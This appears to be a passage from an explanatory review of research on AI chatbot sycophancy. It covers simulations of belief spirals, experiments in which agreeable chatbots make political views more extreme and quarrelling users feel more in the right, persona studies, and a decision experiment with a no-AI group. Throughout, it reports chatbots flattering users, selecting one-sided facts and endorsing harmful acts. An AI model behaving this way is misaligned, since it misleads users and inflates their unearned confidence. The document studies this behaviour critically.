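The difference between 40% and 64% matters a lot over a long conversation. The table below uses these numbers in a simpler calculation than the researchers' simulation. It assumes that a user starts at 50%, always states the claim she thinks is more likely (tossing a coin if both seem equally likely), and continues until she has 12 more facts for one side than for the other.

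| Bot | Chance that a reply supports the false claim after the user states it | Users who become 99% sure of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 0.8% |
| Lying, flatters in 10% of rounds | 46% | 4.5% |
| Truthful, always picks between two facts | 64% | 27% |
| Lying, always flatters | 100% | 50% |

If the bot always lies to flatter, the user's first coin toss determines what they end up believing. If it lies in fewer than one in six rounds, the facts still move users towards the truth on average, but less strongly, and an unlucky run leads more of them away from it.

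### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate. The first set paired a bot that could invent facts with a naive user, who assumed the bot was impartial. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10% than with an impartial bot. At 100%, half the users ended up more than 99% confident in the false claim, as in the simple calculation. The other half became just as confident in the true claim.

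Limiting the bot to true facts made spirals less common, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate, so stopping a chatbot from making things up helps with only part of the problem. The misleading Moon-landing argument in the previous section works the same way, except that the persuader, rather than the user, chooses the side.

The researchers then simulated informed users, who know that the bot may flatter them but not how often. An informed user starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely. She estimates the rate from how often the replies agree with her and gives the replies less weight as her estimate rises.

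Spirals were far less common among informed users at every sycophancy rate. With a lying bot, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial one at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%. They declined at higher rates because users soon notice a bot that agrees with nearly everything. A truthful bot misled informed users more often than the lying bot did, probably because a selection of real facts includes some that go against the user and so looks more like impartial evidence.

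### How much awareness can help

An informed user can correct for the bot's selection by giving supporting facts less weight and opposing facts more. Suppose she knows that a truthful bot sees two facts and reports one that supports her claim if it can. It will find support 84% of the time if her claim is true and 64% of the time if it is false. A supporting fact should therefore multiply her odds by 84/64, or about 1.3, instead of the 1.5 a naive user would apply. An opposing fact should divide her odds by 2.25, because the bot would report one only if both facts opposed her claim. These corrections move her towards the truth on average, whereas a naive user who has stated the false claim would, on average, become more confident in it after the same replies. If the bot always lied to flatter, a user who knew this would ignore it and stay at 50%.

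The remaining spirals occur because the informed user doesn't know the sycophancy rate. If a moderately flattering bot keeps supporting her, she may conclude that it is fairly impartial and that she is right. This can't happen often, because her assumptions about how bots choose their replies are correct, which makes her well calibrated across the whole range of bots she considers possible. Of the claims she holds with at least 99% confidence, no more than about 1 in 100 can be false across that range, so her error rate can be higher with some bots only if it is lower with others.

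Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk matters when very many people use chatbots. But in their model, replacing a naive user with an informed one removes most of the risk, a more hopeful result than The Decoder's headline would lead readers to expect.

It is less clear whether real people would benefit as much. The Decoder describes the model as an upper limit on how well people can resist, since real people reason less well than the simulated users. The informed simulated user also knows exactly how the replies were chosen, which people can't learn from a warning that chatbots flatter.

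### What the model leaves out

The simulated user learns only from the bot, but a real user might also read a newspaper or ask a doctor. Suppose a naive user who leans towards the false claim gets one fact from an impartial source for every reply from the truthful but selective bot. On average, the bot adds 0.28 net facts per round for the false claim (0.64 − 0.36) and the other source adds 0.20 for the true one (0.60 − 0.40), so she still drifts slowly towards the false claim. With two outside facts per reply, she would drift towards the true one instead. She would need six if the bot lied every time.

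One strong piece of evidence can outweigh many weak ones. If a user has reached odds of 130 to 1 for the false claim, a test result that is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is false lowers her confidence to about 12%. But she has to look for such evidence and accept it. If she searches only for support, a search engine will give her much the same selection of evidence as the bot.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, added outside evidence to a related model and reached a similar conclusion. When the bot strongly echoes a user who is very receptive to flattery, her belief settles firmly on one side. Strong, genuine evidence can still reverse this, but it is harder if the bot cherry-picks its facts. Ghosh and colleagues build the feedback between user and bot into their equations, so their results describe what that feedback would do and are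 not evidence that it happens to real people.

Spirals of this kind should be a risk mainly for people who talk to a chatbot about the same subject for a long time. The truthful bot needs about 43 rounds on average to give a user 12 net facts for a false claim that she keeps stating. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments averaged seven exchanges, and in seven rounds even a bot that always lied could raise her confidence only from 50% to 94%. But the factor of 1.5 is an assumption. If replies were more convincing and each one tripled the odds, five would be enough to pass 99%.

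A truthful bot may also run out of new facts in a long conversation, and a user who notices a repeated point should not count it twice.

The user in the model restates her view in every round, which most people don't do. This always gives the bot a current view to support, but it also helps her recover from a false belief. If a run of opposing facts changes her mind, she states the true claim and the bot starts supporting that instead. If she states a view only once, at the beginning, and the truthful bot keeps supporting it, the share of users who become 99% sure of the false claim in the simple calculation above rises from 27% to 50%. If she instead restates her view each round but sometimes voices her doubts, stating each claim with the probability she assigns to it, the share is about 15%.

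## Experiments with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

The simulated users in the previous section became surer of their beliefs because a chatbot kept supporting what they said. To find out whether this happens to real people, researchers assign some participants to a chatbot instructed to agree with them and others to one instructed to challenge them, then compare the two groups. Some experiments also include a group that talks about something unrelated, so researchers can tell whether agreement raised people's confidence or disagreement lowered it.

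### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues first released *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* in September 2025. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, had a short chat with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. One version of the chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's view, another had instructions to question it and open the participant up to other perspectives, and a third had no special instructions. The control group chatted with the AI about owning dogs and cats.

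The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, covered below, tested which part of the agreeable chatbot's behaviour was responsible.

The agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04 (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the chat about pets. These changes are small. Someone who supported gun control at 80 out of 100 would end up at about 83 after talking to the agreeable chatbot, whereas the persuasive chatbots in the British experiments moved people by more than 9 points on average.

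Accounts conflict on whether the disagreeable chatbot also made people less certain. The abstract by Rathje and colleagues reports that it did, and Hedrih repeats this, but other press accounts report no difference from the control group. Both could be true. For example, if certainty falls by 2 points after a disagreeable chat and by 1 point after a control chat about pets, the 1-point difference between the groups may be too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that agreement raises certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that disagreement lowers it.

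Extremity is also an awkward measure of a disagreeable chatbot's effect, because such a chatbot pushes people towards the midpoint and sometimes past it. Someone who moves from 60 to 40 has changed sides, but their extremity is 10 both before and after. An agreeable chatbot pushes people away from the midpoint, so a shift in opinion usually shows up as a rise in extremity. The fall of 2.28 points may therefore understate how far the disagreeable chatbot moved people's opinions.

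GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The main results thus come from a chatbot instructed to agree with its users, which most people don't use when they ask about gun control.

The agreeable chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the rise in certainty, because nobody can say how certain a person ought to be about gun control. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent and empathetic, and a few minutes of agreement can't have changed that. If people already rated themselves too highly on average, which is common for traits like these, the chat made their self-assessments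 less accurate.

### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot can validate people's views and also supply facts that support them. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or challenged the participant. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results did not depend on one company's model.

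People whose chatbot gave facts for their own side ended up with more extreme opinions than people whose chatbot gave facts against it. When the chatbot gave no facts, whether it agreed or disagreed made no detectable difference to people's opinions. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts changed people's opinions and certainty, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

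This fits Batista and Griffiths's explanation that the choice of evidence causes the harm, as well as the persuasion experiments, in which chatbots without facts lost most of their influence. However, validation alone could have had an effect of about a point that the experiment didn't detect. If the five groups were equal in size, each had only about 240 people, and the effects in the first experiment were only two or three points.

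People may not be able to judge from a chatbot's manner how much it is influencing them. A dry list of facts supporting a user's side may change her opinion more than gushing praise for her thoughtfulness, which may even put her on her guard. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research in which people often recognised excessive flattery, but in many cases found an AI more authentic when it subtly shifted its stance towards theirs.

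Participants in the political experiments made a similar misjudgement. They tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. When participants had a choice, they preferred to talk to the agreeable ones.

### Who was in the wrong

People also ask chatbots to judge their behaviour towards others. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study of such advice in Science in March 2026. Its best-known result is that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the differences it reports must be in percentage points. On the Reddit posts described earlier, the models exceeded humans by 51, and no percentage increase on the human rate of zero could give that figure. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to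 do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The models therefore endorsed about 87% of the actions, not the 58% or so that a 48% relative increase would give.

That rate leaves out replies that took no explicit position. The median number of replies per model that did take one was 885, or about 29% of the 3,027. A typical model therefore explicitly endorsed the user's action in roughly a quarter of all its replies and rejected it in a much smaller share. Cheng and colleagues argue that a neutral reply can still work as approval. If a user describes a plan and the chatbot offers tips for carrying it out, the user may reasonably take the tips as approval of the plan.

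The general requests allow a fairer comparison with humans than the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. But the human replies to the general requests came from newspaper columnists and Reddit users with the most upvoted answers, and both groups may be blunter than a friend would be. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto a document. A typical model took an explicit position on only 1,432 of them, and the models endorsed the act in an average of 47% of such replies.

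The models in that test included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, but a newer model shows some of the same tendency. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from either side. In 25% of them, it told both sides they were not at fault. This test doesn't need human judges to set a standard, though in some conflicts neither person is at fault.

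### Feeling in the right and making up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to see how such approval affects them. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four quarrels. They read a reply that either approved of or criticised their behaviour, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they would be to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing how they behaved. In the third, the live chat described in the first section, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds.

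| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the difference in points between people with the approving AI and people with the critical one. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes that, for the imagined quarrels, the researchers told the comparison AI to be critical of the user but polite. They left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. The reason is sensible, but without a neutral group it is unclear how much of each difference comes from the criticism.

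The percentage differences that Cheng and colleagues report suggest that the averages in the live chat were about 5.2 with the approving AI and 4.2 with the critical one. After talking to the critical AI, people on average placed themselves close to the middle of the scale, as neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

The effects were smaller for people's own quarrels than for imagined ones, perhaps because people knew much more about their own. A person who remembers what her sister said, and what happened the last time, has more to weigh against a chatbot's opinion than someone who has just read a paragraph about a stranger's quarrel.

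The effect on accuracy is clearest for the imagined quarrels, where the AI's approval moved people away from the verdict of Reddit's users, a reasonable but imperfect standard. The live chats had no such verdict, and the AI had only the participant's side of the story. Some participants may have been in the right, and the critical AI would have misled them. Being more willing to apologise is also not always an improvement.

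The rating also mixes belief with confidence. A woman who is certain that she and her sister were equally to blame would choose the middle of the scale, and so might a woman who has no idea who was to blame. If either of them moves up a point, the experiments can't show whether she changed her view of what happened or became surer of a view she already leaned towards.

The letters participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel are better evidence than their ratings of what they might do. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants with the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the approving AI. The experiments didn't track whether anyone reconciled.

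Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. A chatbot that doesn't mention how the sister felt leaves out the facts that would most weaken the user's case, much as a one-sided list does in a political discussion.

When the verdict was the same, a warm, human-like tone and a neutral, machine-like one made no significant difference to either outcome. This is consistent with the finding that validation had little effect on political opinions. But the verdict clearly mattered in replies about quarrels, where it was the main difference between the critical and approving versions. A likely reason is that an outsider's judgement is evidence about who behaved badly, which is why people ask for it, while a chatbot's bare agreement about abortion gives them no new information.

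### Trust and coming back

People rated the approving AI more highly. In the live chat, its ratings were 0.46 points higher for quality, 0.43 for trust in its ability and 0.45 for trust in its integrity, all on seven-point scales. People's willingness to use it again for similar questions was also 0.61 points higher. The study's title says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but the researchers measured people's intention to return after a single conversation.

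People who trusted a source less were not always less influenced by it. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated a reply as better and more trustworthy when they were told that it came from a person than when they were told that it came from an AI. But an approving reply made them feel about equally right under either label.

However, the effect was larger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants often called the approving AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", just as participants in the political experiments thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased. Seeing the adviser as objective may have made people more receptive. But the researchers did not vary this perception at random, so people who accepted the adviser's verdict may have then described it as objective.

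These ratings don't show whether people like agreement or only dislike criticism. Naveed and Fain's experiment helps answer this because it included an ordinary chatbot as well as agreeable ones. They used system prompts (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) to give GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona judged claims on their merits and held its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic one supported the user but could raise concerns gently, while the strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline persona had no added instructions.

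When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona still ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona on 8.7%. Then 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

Participants gave the lowest ratings to the objective persona, which challenged them. On five-point scales it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline on these measures or on respect. The baseline was already quite agreeable, so there may have been little room for more agreement to raise ratings. On one set of two-choice questions, it chose the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with the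 50% expected from a neutral chatbot.

It is unclear what people disliked about the objective persona, because Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement. The persona may have expressed its disagreement coldly, in which case a more tactful version could avoid the penalty. If people dislike hearing that they may be wrong, tact would help less. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* points to a related difficulty, because its participants tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic.

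How highly people rated a persona was also a poor guide to its usefulness. In a separate experiment, 198 people each used one of the four personas for feedback on two emails. The emails improved with every persona, and their final quality did not differ significantly between personas, even though the objective persona received lower ratings in the discussions.

### Confidence after a discussion

Naveed and Fain also asked people how confident they were in their opinions before and after each discussion. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between the personas (p = 0.298), so the experiment provides no good evidence that the sycophantic personas made people surer than the objective one did. Because the experiment had no group without AI, some or all of the increase might have come from spending a few minutes thinking and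 writing about a four-day week.

Some people's confidence moved in the opposite direction from the average. It fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 21 discussions with the objective persona and 5 with the baseline. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of a fall were 5.1 times as high with the objective persona, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 13.6.

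The full set of figures is less consistent than that comparison suggests. Confidence fell in 7.0% of discussions with the mildly sycophantic persona and in 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. If agreement protected confidence, the strongly sycophantic persona should have produced the fewest falls. Some people may have become suspicious of a chatbot that endorsed everything, or the baseline's figure may have been low by chance. The overall test for differences among the four personas fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

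People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, again with no significant difference between personas. Their opinions became more extreme in 19% of discussions with the objective persona and in 26% to 28% with the others, a difference in the direction expected from Rathje and colleagues' results. The experiment had only about 50 people per persona, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the political experiments.

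The objective persona was also much milder than a chatbot instructed to disagree, since it could agree with people when it judged their arguments to be sound.

None of these experiments settles how ordinary chatbots affect people who would otherwise have asked nobody. The next section covers *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a large experiment that included a group with no AI. It found that AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings.

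### Why disagreement may do less than agreement

In the political experiments, agreement clearly made people more certain, but it is less clear that disagreement made them less certain. Extremity changed by similar amounts in both directions, rising 2.68 points after agreement and falling 2.28 after disagreement.

Under Bayes' rule, when an adviser usually agrees, its rarer disagreement is more informative and should change a person's confidence more. For example, the chatbot from the first section agrees with 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so its agreement should raise a person's confidence from 60% to 75%. It disagrees with 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and should lower her confidence from 60% to 33%.

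People might react less because they discount a source that contradicts them. If a user thinks a chatbot would have argued against her whatever she said, she learns nothing from its disagreement and should stay at 60%. Participants in the political experiments did see the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people whose expectations had been met tended to dismiss an AI's contradictory suggestions, often assuming it was malfunctioning.

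Discounting the disagreement of a chatbot instructed to disagree would be reasonable, but discounting only that chatbot would be a mistake, because the agreeable one was also following instructions and its agreement was just as uninformative.

However, discounting can't be the full explanation. People thought the disagreeable chatbots were biased, but these chatbots still moved them towards the midpoint by nearly as much as the agreeable ones moved them away from it. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted AI less than a person but were no less affected by it. And people may call a chatbot biased because they have already rejected its arguments, in which case the perceived bias didn't cause the rejection.

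Ceiling effects are an even weaker explanation, because they can't account for why confidence rose after agreement but did not clearly fall after disagreement. A person who starts 80% certain can gain at most 20 points but can lose 80, so the limits of the scale should make a rise harder to detect than a fall. They might be one reason the increases after agreement were so small.

Weak counterarguments are a more promising explanation. Rathje and colleagues told their disagreeable chatbot to question people's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, which it could do without arguing strongly for the other side. The British chatbots, which were instructed to persuade, moved people who initially disagreed by about 15 points. The third political experiment also found no detectable effect of agreeing or disagreeing without facts. A person who supports gun control may easily answer a question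 such as "have you considered how rural families see this?" and feel more secure in her view afterward.

The asymmetry could also come from the discussion itself. For example, talking about a subject might add 2 points to anyone's certainty, whatever the chatbot says, while the chatbot's agreement adds another 2 and its disagreement subtracts 2. Certainty would then rise by 4 points after an agreeable chat and stay the same after a disagreeable one, even though agreement and disagreement had equally strong effects. A control group that talked about pets would not reveal this, because it would not get the 2-point increase from discussing gun control.

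Several results fit this last explanation. Confidence rose on average in Naveed and Fain's discussions, without a clear difference between personas. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so discussion alone may have little effect on it. Extremity is also the measure on which agreement and disagreement had nearly equal effects. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need a control group that has a balanced discussion of the same topic, and they would need to give the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots the same number of facts, of equal quality.

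The rise and the fall may also differ less than they seem to. A fall that is not statistically significant can still be real, and a significant rise alongside a non-significant fall does not show that the two differ in size. Researchers have to compare the sizes directly to establish that.

### Certain, extreme or unwilling to reconsider

People can become more certain of a view and stay open-minded, though others often take rising certainty as a sign of a closed mind. A voter who is sure that her country should accept more refugees may still read the best arguments against it, while someone with only a vague opinion may refuse to discuss it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) makes a related distinction by counting separately the people who reverse their position, those who hold it more strongly after the AI agrees, and those who keep it but become less certain after the AI disagrees.

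A count of changed minds would not include the last group, but people who keep an opinion and become less confident in it may be easier to persuade the next time they hear a good counterargument. Naveed and Fain's objective persona may have had this kind of effect, since it left more people less confident without significantly increasing how often they changed their ratings.

The closest measure of openness in these experiments is willingness to repair a quarrel, which changed less than people's feeling of being right. In the live chat, approval raised the feeling of being right by about one point and lowered willingness to repair by half a point. People can apologise because they value the friendship while still believing they were right, or privately admit fault but be too proud to say so.

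In the long run, people's choices about what to hear may matter more than the effect of a single chat. Participants in the political experiments preferred the agreeable chatbots, so a disagreeable one that works well in a laboratory would do little good if people closed it after the first objection. Those who most need to hear the other side may be the quickest to leave. Random assignment makes the experiments trustworthy, but it also hides this problem because participants don't choose their chatbot.

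## Whether ordinary AI advice pushes decisions to extremes

The agreeable chatbots in the previous section had been told to agree with users. Most people use ordinary chatbots, which also tend to take the user's side, but less strongly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested whether an ordinary chatbot's advice leaves people more extreme than no advice would. They recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave them decisions drawn from a set of 30.

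### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The researchers took the tasks from an earlier economics study, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result. Some had a correct answer, such as the total tax on an income of $50,000. Others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In most tasks, the decision could affect people's pay.

Each person did ten tasks. After reading about a task, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot or a chat with a more sycophantic one, and made their decision afterwards. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.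 The chats lasted about three minutes and opened with a ready-made message that stated the person's leaning.

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for one side or the other and had another LLM record which came up in about 10,000 conversations. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the side the user leaned toward. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

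The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every one of them raised more arguments for the user's side than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so that chatbot was not unusually restrained. Models have shown no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

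### The gap between people who lean opposite ways

If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart. The researchers therefore measured the gap between the two sides' average decisions. For example, without a chat, people who lean towards generosity might send the stranger $1.80 on average and the others $0.60, a gap of $1.20. If the averages after a chat are $1.70 and $0.70, the gap has narrowed to $1.00. If they are $2.00 and $0.40, it has widened to $1.60. To combine results measured in dollars, percentages and hours, the researchers divided each change in the gap by the standard deviation of the decisions people made without a chat. If that standard deviation is $1.00, narrowing the gap by $0.20 counts as a change of 0.2 standard deviations.

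Without a chat, the real gap averaged about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or roughly a fifth, and both sides moved by about the same amount. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. So the extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the narrowing, but it did not drive people further apart than having no AI chat.

Two of the conversations illustrate the difference. Both participants had $3 and were leaning towards putting little of it into a fund shared with two strangers. The ordinary chatbot worked out that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, but when the participant asked what it would do, it suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant gave $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other participant to trust his past experience of ungenerous people, and he gave nothing.

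The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of them the change was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10). The gap widened at that level in only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance alone would typically produce one or two such results in each direction.

The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect somewhat. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind had to switch to the other side, even if the chat had merely confused them. When the researchers used people's certainty about the better option in those three tasks, the overall narrowing was 0.14. Confusion is a poor explanation for the rest, because most decisions on the other tasks were far from the ends of the scale and people became more accurate after chatting.

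### What the experts predicted

The researchers also asked 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. Most (82.3%) also predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10.0% expected a narrowing as large as the one that occurred. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have led them to give it too much weight.

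Few experts predicted that the gap would narrow, and most of those who did gave answers implying that flattery would backfire, for instance by making people suspicious enough to reconsider. If flattery had backfired, more sycophancy should have narrowed the gap further, but it had the opposite effect. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the gap would narrow and that sycophancy would counteract the narrowing.

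### Whether the extra confidence was earned

After each decision, people rated how certain they were that the best answer was close to theirs. Both chatbots made them more certain. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people also became more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The table shows each chatbot's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations. The adjusted figures account for differences between people and between tasks.

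| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| The same, adjusted | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| The same, adjusted | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, all other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

At least some of the certainty people gained from the ordinary chatbot was justified, because their errors also shrank. Certainty rose by 0.16 standard deviations and error fell by 0.12, but the two are on different scales, so comparing them can't show how much was justified. Only a measure of calibration, or how closely people's certainty matched their accuracy, could show that.

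The more sycophantic chatbot made people at least as certain as the other chatbot did, but it improved their accuracy no more, and only about a third as much after adjustment. If certainty had followed accuracy, the chatbot that helped less should also have made people less certain. This only hints that the chatbot's agreement raised confidence by itself, because the difference in accuracy is uncertain (p = 0.09 after adjustment and 0.54 before).

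Results from the tasks without a correct answer add to the suspicion. On those tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot raised users' certainty clearly more than the ordinary one did, although it offered fewer facts. What those users learned does not seem to justify their extra certainty.

People also rated how certain they were that the best decision lay on the side they had first favoured. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in certainty between the two sides by 0.12 standard deviations, while the ordinary chatbot left it unchanged or narrowed it slightly. Users of the more sycophantic chatbot decided much as they would have without AI, but were more certain that their original leaning was right.

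### Correcting for the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model of how slanted advice can bring people's views closer together. Each user starts with an estimate. The AI has its own evidence but shifts its advice towards each user's leaning. A user who expects this shift subtracts it before using the advice.

Suppose Ana thinks a company will earn $70,000 next year and Ben thinks $30,000, while the AI's evidence points to $50,000. Both give the advice a weight of 0.5 after subtracting whatever slant they expect. In thousands of dollars, the model gives these results:

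| Actual slant | Slant they expect | The AI tells Ana and Ben | After subtracting the expected slant | Final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | | | 70 and 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 65 and 35 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 80 and 20 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 40 |

With w as the weight on the advice, the general formula is:

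change in the gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Users who correctly expect how much the AI slants its advice discount the slant and recover the AI's evidence, so the gap narrows however sycophantic the AI is. But if the AI is more sycophantic than they are used to, they mistake the extra slant for evidence. In the last row of the table, the extra slant exactly cancels the narrowing, which resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot.

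The experiment doesn't establish that people make this correction, though. In the third row, Ana and Ben expect no slant, and their gap still narrows. According to the formula, this happens whenever the unexpected slant is less than half of the original gap. A moderately slanted adviser can therefore narrow the gap even between users who expect no slant, if it passes on enough real information.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by only 0.10 among the rest, which the researchers cite as support for their model. Regular users may have learned to expect slant. But regular users also found the conversations more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight.

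The formula can be used to tell these explanations apart. Replacing the ordinary chatbot with the more sycophantic one should widen the gap by 2w times the added slant, however much slant people expect. If regular users and the others differed only in their expectations, the gap should grow by the same amount in both groups. It grew by about 0.23 among regular users and 0.06 among the others, which fits a difference in weight better. The researchers did not test whether those two figures differ by more than chance.

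Other studies give mixed evidence on whether users expect slant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed that it agreed reflexively and stopped trusting its evaluations. But these complaints appeared in only about 1.3% of the discussions analysed, and people who hadn't noticed the agreement couldn't have reported it. Participants in the political experiments tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased, which suggests that users don't routinely correct for slant. The informed users in the simulation of delusional spiralling faced a harder problem than Ana and Ben, because they had to work out the bot's sycophancy from its replies.

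### Information and its rivals

Information seems to have brought the two sides closer together, judging by the content of the conversations. The gap was smaller when the ordinary chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, the gap was also smaller when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann found little support for several other explanations:

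- People might have listened harder to opposing arguments because these were newer to them. But a supporting argument was linked to a wider gap at least as strongly as an opposing one was linked to a narrower gap.
- Flattery might have made criticism easier to accept. But opposing arguments and facts were no more effective when more supporting arguments came with them.
- The chat might have made people think for longer. But longer chats did not bring them closer together, and neither did chats in which the AI asked more questions.

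The researchers did not vary any of these features at random, so this evidence is only correlational. Their case against extra thinking time as an explanation is the weakest. Nearly all the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of time, and the people who had no chat also had no extra minutes to reconsider. A group that spent three minutes thinking alone would have shown whether extra time mattered.

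### Why other studies found harm

Much of the apparent conflict with earlier studies comes from their comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did, but comparison with a condition without AI showed that most of this difference arose because the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together. Without that condition, the result would have seemed to prove that sycophancy drives people to extremes.

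Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels compared approving AI with critical AI, so the criticism may account for much of the effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In that study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies could both be correct, because blaming someone is different from feeling in the right or being unwilling to apologise.

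Rathje and colleagues had a control group, so comparison groups can't explain the political results. But in their study too, only chatbots instructed to agree made opinions more extreme. Those chatbots also made people more certain, as the more sycophantic chatbot did here. The results still differ on whether such a chatbot shifts people's positions as well as their confidence.

The subject matter could explain that. One of the 30 tasks was to decide how many gallons of cola a small business should produce. Few people have a settled view on that, and a single calculation can change their minds. Someone who has argued about abortion for years has heard most of the arguments and may see her opinion as part of who she is. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account. On both subjects it has less new information to offer, so the slant may matter more.

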